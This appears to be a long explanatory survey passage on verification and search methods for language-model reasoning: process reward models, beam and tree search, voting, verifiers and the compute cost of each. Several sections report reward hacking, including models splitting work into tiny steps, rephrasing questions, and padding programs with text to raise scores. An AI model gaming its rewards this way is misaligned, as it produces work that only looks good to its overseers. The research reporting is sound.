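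Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma 2 models. Beam search with the combined score was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The two methods differ in both the scores and how they use them. With the 9-billion-parameter model, using the new scores only to rank finished solutions raised accuracy by about 4%, so search seems to account for the rest of the gain. The paper gives the reduction in computation as 1.5 to 5 times in its abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results.

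The method also worked as a training signal. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. Adding progress to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter generator, so the method does not just train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of progress produced generators that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a step that rephrases it, so those steps earned high rewards.

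### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

The best-known evidence against step rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. It gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
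- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the generator finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by the game-playing program AlphaGo. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each position, but this could trap it among mediocre solutions. The search also needed a model to estimate the value of each position, and that model was hard to train. AlphaGo had improved by repeatedly training its value model on the results of its own searches, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle.

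Thinking models are also hard to judge step by step because they often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, so an early passage gives little indication of how the solution will end.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME when trained with rewards only for right answers and the correct format. Large gains are therefore possible without step rewards, though step rewards might still have added to them. DeepSeek gives no figures for its failed attempts and says that they do not rule out the methods it tried. It says that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide a search, but that they brought too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

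### Step rewards that have worked since

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Save the Good Prefix* that 88% of wrong solutions contained at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. Training that judges only the final answer penalises these correct steps along with the mistake. On eight of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. However, it had up to 1,024 more attempts per problem when continuing, so some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts.

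Their method uses a process reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution. A solution that matches the answer key gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the text before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. Training then subtracts the group's average reward. If every solution in a group is wrong and the first error comes halfway through each, the first halves get +0.25 and the second halves get −0.25. With answer-only rewards, all of these solutions would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

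The table shows average accuracy (%) over eight sets of mathematics problems.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only rewards | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer reward mixed with average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Reward for text before the first error | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Simply mixing in the step scores made all three models worse, which supports DeepSeek's scepticism. Using the discriminator only to locate the first error improved all three by 1.4 to 1.9 points and made each training step take only about 10% longer.

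Reward hacking did appear, as the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last stretch of text before the error. Their result answers DeepSeek's objections for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but R1 has 671 billion, and reward hacking may be harder to control at that scale.

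Other methods also rely mainly on the answer key. *VeriGate* frames the problem as adding step scores without losing the reliability of outcome rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the step scores of wrong solutions so that they average zero. The scores can then favor some wrong solutions over others without giving wrong solutions a bonus as a group. *DeepSearch* (2025) returns to tree search during training. It chooses the most promising position anywhere in the tree instead of working down from the top each time, and the model also learns from the wrong path it was most confident in. Choosing that path instead of a random wrong one raised average accuracy by 0.86 points.

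Answer keys are still the usual basis for training where they exist. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call checkable outcomes a strong foundation and learned scores only proxies for the real goal. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics training because their correctness is hard to determine. When it later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs, it had to use a learned verifier, which scored whole proofs rather than individual steps.

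### Step scores against a plain vote

When used to choose among finished solutions, a process reward model also has to beat majority voting, which needs no discriminator. Ding and colleagues compared 12 process reward models on the same sets of eight solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. They repeated the test with a weaker generator and most of the same discriminators. The table shows average accuracy (%) for some of the discriminators and their F1 scores on ProcessBench, which measure how well each finds the first error.

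| Solution chosen by | Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions | Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.7 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.1 | 55.4 | 73.5 |
| SCAN-Pro | 70.1 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| Model trained on PRM800K | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM | 69.3 | 57.5 | 42.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 69.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| Perfect choice | 75.7 | 65.0 | – |

With Qwen's solutions, the best process reward models beat the vote by only 1.4 points, a fifth of the possible gain. Two of the 12 did worse than the vote. Nearly all of SCAN-Pro's advantage came from the olympiad problems, where it scored 47.7% and the vote scored 43.0%. The two scored the same on MATH. With Llama's solutions, which contained more mistakes, the best discriminator gained 4.3 points. Step scores are therefore most useful when the most common answer is often wrong but some of the solutions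 are right.

A method that judges steps can beat a vote without being better than judging whole solutions, because a vote does not judge solutions. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that when reliable step scores are available, process reward models often do better than outcome reward models at selection and search. It finds a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better.

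### Does finding errors predict better search?

The same survey warns that a discriminator's accuracy at judging solutions or steps may not match its performance in best-of-N, search or reinforcement learning, and recommends testing each discriminator in its intended use. The Qwen team had already found that its best model for locating errors was not its best for selecting solutions.

In Ding and colleagues' results, the link between finding errors and choosing correct solutions depends on which model generated the solutions. Across the ten process reward models with a ProcessBench score and selection accuracy for both generators, the correlation between the two measures is 0.80 for Qwen's solutions but only 0.34 for Llama's. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.) EurusPRM-Stage2 is poor at finding errors and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is much better, yet EurusPRM-Stage2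 chose more accurately among Llama's solutions. These figures cover selection among finished solutions and do not directly measure search, in which the discriminator must judge incomplete solutions.

One possible reason is that choosing between steps only requires ranking them correctly. Suppose a discriminator gives every right step 0.7 and every wrong step 0.6. It will always choose the right step, but if it accepts everything above 0.5, it will never report an error. Ding and colleagues also point to the training labels, since labels made from sampled continuations are better suited to choosing solutions than to locating mistakes.

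### What would settle the question

No published study has compared step labels with whole-solution labels while keeping everything else the same and measuring results for all three aims. Lightman and colleagues came closest in their experiments with small models, but they tested only selection and used a large model instead of human labellers.

A decisive experiment would start with one set of solutions to problems that current models often get wrong, ideally including proofs. Experts would spend equal time labelling steps to train one group of discriminators and judging whole solutions to train another. A third group would learn from final answers, where these exist, and a fourth from estimates of how likely each step is to lead to a correct solution. All the discriminators would start from the same model. Researchers would then use each one to select solutions, guide a search and train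 a generator, with equal computation in every comparison and majority voting as a baseline. Experts who did not know which method had produced a solution would grade both its reasoning and its answer.

The training runs would have to be long enough, and the models large enough, for reward hacking to appear. If step labels still produced better answers and better reasoning than whole-solution labels, DeepSeek's objection would apply only to the process reward models available at the time. If only the reasoning were better, developers would have to decide how much they value sound reasoning when the answer is already right.

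## Is guided search worth its cost?

Guided search uses computation to generate steps that it later discards and to score steps when deciding which to keep. The same computation could instead generate a larger number of complete solutions, with a vote or a discriminator choosing among them. Search is worthwhile only if it beats these simpler methods with the same amount of computation, but many papers compare it with greedy decoding instead. In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues note that reported gains over greedy decoding are routinely 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, and they call for a standard way to report the computation used.

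### What to count

A fair comparison counts every token the generator writes, including those in discarded branches, and every token the discriminator uses. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for a model that both solves problems and writes out its checks. If it writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

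*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*).

Suppose each solution gets 32 checks, each twice as long as the solution. Generating and checking four solutions then produces as much text as a vote over 4 × (1 + 64) = 260 solutions. Counting only the solutions would mean comparing the method with a vote over four. The formula leaves out the text that the model reads, and it does not apply to process reward models that score a solution in one pass, which use much less compute.

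Guided search can take much longer than writing complete solutions in parallel, even when both use the same number of tokens. A computer with enough processors can write 100 solutions at the same time, but a search has to wait for the scores after each step before it can begin the next.

### Changing only the discriminator's accuracy

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen and colleagues tested how accurate a discriminator must be for search to help. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrote programs for two tasks. One was to turn questions into database queries, with 400 questions from a test called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird. The other was to solve 500 GSM8K problems in Python. The researchers compared three methods:

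- Best-of-N chooses among five complete programs.
- Iterative correction has the generator revise the best program for up to ten rounds, and stops early if the score is nearly perfect or has stopped improving.
- Tree search adds one line or clause to the most promising partial program, completes the program in several ways, and gives the new line the highest score among the completed programs.

To simulate a discriminator, the researchers calculated a score from the known answer and inverted it at random. At an accuracy setting of 80%, for example, a correct program got an incorrect program's score 20% of the time.

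Tree search did worse than best-of-N and iterative correction when the discriminator's accuracy was set to 80% or below. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to lead. Iterative correction was usually no better than best-of-N until the discriminator was perfect. In these simulations, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long per problem as the other two methods, mainly because it kept completing partial programs in order to score them. Scoring the partial programs directly would have been faster, but models struggled to do so in early tests.

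Chen and colleagues then tested real discriminators on pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the right program got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, with program results | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge, with program results | 88.5 | 85.1 | – |
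| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with program results | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

Running the programs helped the most. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird, the model had given the higher score to a program that would not run. Only GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K was clearly above 90% accuracy, and the researchers left it out of the full tests because it was too expensive.

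The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with a real discriminator and with a perfect one. The real discriminator is the trained CodeLlama on Spider and Bird, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K. Both use program results.

| | Best-of-N | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, real | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider, perfect | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, real | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
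| Bird, perfect | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, real | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

With real discriminators, neither of the more complex methods beat best-of-N by a statistically significant margin. Tree search was too slow to run on all 500 GSM8K problems, so its apparent lead there comes from only 100. On Bird, tree search took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for best-of-N. Best-of-N could have sampled many more programs in that time, so a comparison that gave both methods equal time would probably have been even less favourable to tree search.

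These results come from a weak generator and the discriminators of early 2024. Discriminators have improved a lot since then, as the results on ProcessBench show, so 90% accuracy is probably achievable now on problems like these. But generators have improved too, so a search has fewer mistakes to prevent on easy problems.

### How the best method depends on difficulty

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems. PaLM 2 generated the solutions, and a process reward model trained on sampled continuations scored the steps. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search, which continues a step a little further before scoring it, generally did worse than the other methods with the same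 amount of computation.

The researchers then sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. In the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues explain that the generator already solves easy problems often, so a stronger search mostly amplifies flaws in the scores. On harder problems, few complete samples are correct, and guidance produces more correct ones.

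Choosing the method for each problem by its difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter as many solutions, for example 16 instead of 64. But this comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples used to estimate each problem's difficulty, far more than the 48 solutions saved. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

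PaLM 2 showed a similar pattern when trained to revise its answers. Easy problems benefited most from one long series of revisions, while hard ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. The model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a discriminator to choose among the versions.

Extra computation while answering can sometimes replace a larger model. Snell and colleagues found that on easy and intermediate problems, PaLM 2 with extra computation could outperform a model about 14 times as large when both used the same total computation for training and use. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports that a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen method beat one with 405 billion on MATH500. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for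 Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that the best method depended on the model, the problem's difficulty and the amount of computation available.

### More solutions or more checks

Singhi and colleagues used their formula to compare voting with generative verifiers. The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but when both methods used the same amount of computation, voting did better at most practical budgets. The table gives the verifier's computation as a multiple of voting's. The first two models were trained as verifiers, and the last two were only prompted to verify.

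| | Computation to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting stops improving accuracy after about 128 solutions, so a verifier is useful mainly to someone who has already sampled that many and still wants better answers. It helps most on hard problems, where the right answer is often not the most common one. The thinking model, QwQ-32B, needed the least extra computation, but its 2.5% gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. A trained verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with up to 16 times less computation.

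For users who do run checks, Singhi and colleagues estimate how to divide the compute budget, *C*, between writing solutions and checking them. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39. A tenfold increase in the budget therefore raises the best number of solutions about 3.7 times and the best number of checks per solution about 2.5 times.

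These results do not apply to proofs, because voting doesn't work on them. They also concern finished solutions, so they don't test guided search directly. But they set a high standard for it, since a search that writes out a check of every step may spend even more tokens on judging.

### Discarding the right path early

A search can go wrong even with an accurate discriminator because it relies on many judgments. Suppose a solution requires eight choices, and the discriminator picks the right step 90% of the time at each one. The chance that all eight choices are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 99% accuracy, it is about 92%.

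This calculation assumes that the search keeps only one partial solution, that the generator always produces a correct step, that the discriminator's mistakes are independent, and that no later step can repair a wrong choice. A mistake does less damage if the search keeps several partial solutions or backtracks. If the generator sometimes produces no correct step, the chance of success is lower than 43%.

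Whether 43% is bad depends on how much better the discriminator is than the generator at choosing a step. If the generator alone would choose the right step only half the time, one unguided solution in 256 would be right, and the search would be a huge improvement. If it would already choose correctly 90% of the time, the search would add computation without improving accuracy.

Some steps look wrong but are useful. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied models that analyse data by writing and running code. In one example, the model guessed that a file had a column called "dataset" and got an error, which gave it a chance to look up the real name. Process reward models often gave such steps low scores, even in attempts that later reached the right answer. A search guided by those scores would have dropped those attempts.

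Qiu and colleagues trained a discriminator, DataPRM, that scores a correct step 1, a fatal error 0 and an error the model can still correct 0.5. It also runs code to check the results. Adding the middle score raised best-of-16 accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.9%, so excessive strictness explains at most a small part of the problem. Each check took about 21,500 tokens and 25 seconds, though running checks in parallel reduced the time to about 3 seconds.

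### Exploiting the discriminator

A stronger search finds higher-scoring solutions, but some score well only because of discriminator errors. Qiu and colleagues may have seen this when they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to guide beam search on data-analysis problems. As the search budget grew, accuracy went from 33.56% to 30.89%, then to 32.44%. When DataPRM guided the search, accuracy rose from 35.33% to 38.00%, then to 38.89%.

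Qiu and colleagues suggest that the search exploited errors in the Qwen model's scores. The figures alone are not enough to establish this, because the drop is small and partly reversed, and the Qwen discriminator was trained on mathematics, so it may be unreliable on data analysis. Accuracy fell more steadily when a smaller version of the discriminator was used for best-of-N, which involves no search. It dropped from 29.6% to 24.0% as the number of solutions rose from 4 to 16, while the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 34.7% to 38.0%.

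Snell and colleagues found more direct signs of exploitation by reading the solutions. Some solutions that search favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The researchers suspect that lookahead search did badly because it was best at finding such solutions.

Chen and colleagues found the most extreme case on GSM8K, where CodeLlama judged its own corrections. When asked to fix a program, it often copied the program and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score, but it also stopped the program from running. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. Giving zero to programs that did not run and showing the discriminator the output of the rest raised accuracy to 42.2%.

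### Why more attempts can't fix false acceptances

According to the best-of-N formula described earlier, a discriminator limits accuracy whenever it accepts some wrong solutions. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit in programming. They had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

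Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of them, even the programs that passed the original tests were less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy.

More attempts can also make the accepted programs less reliable. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, so the programs accepted later are mainly for hard problems, where an accepted program is most likely to be wrong.

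Stroebl and colleagues calculated how many attempts a model should make if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. For all four models in this test, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computation cost nothing. If mistakes do enough harm, it is best not to use the model at all. The limit depends on the application and on the model, since the share of false acceptances rose much faster for some models than for others.

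### Backtracking with imperfect scores

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how small errors in step scores add up. In its example, a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. An ideal method would produce all correct strings equally often, so half of their letters would be *a*. If the discriminator's scores are 10% too high for partial strings ending in *a*, step-by-step sampling chooses *a* 52.4% of the time.

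In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's, which is hard to notice given the normal random variation of about five. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, while the random variation is only about 50, so the strings clearly differ from those the ideal method produces. All of the strings are still right, so the harm in this example is a skewed selection of right answers.

Backtracking can correct the skew. The researchers' method, VGB, moves randomly through the tree of partial solutions, either adding a step or removing the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability of that step multiplied by the score after it. The weight for removing the last step is the current score. VGB is therefore more likely to go back when the possible next steps have low scores. Suppose the current score is 0.2 and there are two equally likely next steps. If both would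 lower the score to 0.05, the forward weights add up to 0.05, and VGB goes back with probability 0.2/0.25, or 80%. If both would raise it to 0.4, the forward weights add up to 0.4, and VGB goes back only a third of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB produces complete solutions in nearly the right proportions, however long they are, if every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and finished solutions can be checked exactly. The guarantee requires a number of moves that grows at least with the square of the solution's length, whereas the number of moves in step-by-step sampling without backtracking grows only in proportion to the length. If the scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on computation is much higher.

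The experiments were small and included matching brackets and writing test cases for a simple Python function with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. VGB generally matched the desired mix of outputs better than step-by-step sampling, but it usually needed more computation. Whether the improvement would justify the extra computation on mathematical reasoning is still unknown.

### The methods side by side

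The table lists the main methods covered so far. An arrow leads from the baseline's result to the method's.

| Method | What is judged | By whom | When | Reported result | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward check (Weng and colleagues) | Final answer | Generator | After solving | GSM8K, 60.8% → 65.1% | One solution | 150 extra solutions for three numbers and five candidate answers |
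| Repeated self-checks (Zhao and colleagues) | Whole solution | Generator | After solving | AIME, 4 → 8 of 15 | Vote over 200 | About 130 million tokens per question |
| Trained self-checks (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Whole solution | Generator | After solving | AIME, 52.0% → 57.7% | Vote over 16 | Checks take 24% to 35% as many tokens as solutions |
| Checking and revising (Huang and Yang) | Whole proof | Generator | After each draft | IMO, 31.6% of points → five of six problems solved | Best of 32 | Repeated runs, not matched |
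| Generative verifier (Singhi and colleagues) | Whole solution | Trained copy of the generator | After solving | MATH, 3.8% gain | Vote | 128 times the vote's computation |
| Process reward model (Lightman and colleagues) | Each step | Separate model | After solving | MATH, 69.6% → 78.2% | Vote over 1,860 | 1,860 solutions and 800,000 human labels |
| Sound checker (Stechly and colleagues) | Whole solution | Program | After each attempt | Game of 24, 5% → 42% | One attempt | Up to 25 attempts |
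| Self-evaluation guided beam search (Xie and colleagues) | Each step | Generator | During solving | GSM8K, 80.4% → 80.2% | Self-consistency | 3.7 times the tokens |
| Tree of Thoughts (Yao and colleagues) | Partial solution | Generator | During solving | Game of 24, 9% → 74% | Vote over 100 | $0.74 per game, against $0.47 |
| GRACE (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues) | Each step | Separate model | During solving | GSM8K, 33.3% → 34.3% | Self-consistency | 10 or 20 candidates per step |
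| Beam search with progress scores (Setlur and colleagues) | Each step | Separate model | During solving | MATH, 8% to 10% more accurate | Best-of-N with an outcome reward model | 1.5 to 5 times less computation |
| Tree search (Chen and colleagues) | Completed programs | Trained copy of the generator, with program results | During solving | Bird, 23.7% → 21.7% | Best of five | 16 times the waiting time |

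The rows cannot be ranked by the size of their gains because they use different problems and models, and because improving on a single solution is much easier than improving on a vote among many. Their resource use cannot be compared directly either, since it is measured in tokens for some rows and in dollars or seconds for others.

Even so, the rows for guided search suggest that it is most promising when a few steps matter a lot and the discriminator can recognise them, as in the Game of 24.

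### Choosing how often to verify and when to stop

Giving every problem the same amount of computation wastes it on easy problems and leaves too little for hard ones. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a system with an unreliable score that takes little computation and an exact check that takes much more, such as running a full set of program tests. The system must decide when to write another solution and when to run the check.

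If the system knew how scores related to correctness, the best rule would be to check a solution only if its chance of passing is above a threshold. Suppose writing and scoring a solution takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 10. Suppose also that one solution in five gets a high score and half of those pass, while only 1% of the rest do. Finding a solution that passes then takes 30 units on average if the system checks only high-scoring solutions, and about 102 if it checks all of them.

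In practice, these chances are unknown. ADAP, a method by Dughmi and colleagues, starts with a few solutions and checks those with the highest scores. If none passes, it roughly doubles the budget each round until one does. They prove that ADAP uses, on average, at most 154 times as much computation as the best possible rule, if a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. This bound is very loose, but it holds for both easy and hard problems.

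ADAP did much better than the bound in tests. On 27 competition mathematics problems, it used an average of 1,819 units, while any fixed budget that solved them all used at least 4,597. On 83 programming problems, the figures were 748 and 3,788. With the same average use as ADAP, the best fixed budgets succeeded only 74.4% of the time on the mathematics problems and 88.0% on the programming problems. A rule that used hindsight to choose the successful budget that used the fewest units for each attempt would have used 602 and 180, so there is still room for improvement.

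How often to check within a solution is less settled. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, propose checking more often when the problem is hard or the budget is large. They report 78.5% on MATH500 for a system that adjusts the frequency, compared with 76.1% for checking every step and 73.8% for checking only finished solutions. This is weak evidence, because they matched the methods by generated tokens and left out the computation used for judging. They also conclude that checking every step works best at large budgets even on easy problems, but their figures show that it scored lower there, 87.4% to 89.7%.

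ADAP's results depend on an exact check and on problems the generator can solve. Dughmi and colleagues kept only problems for which at least one sampled solution was correct, which excluded 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would increase its budget forever on a problem the generator can never solve, so the user still has to decide when to give up.
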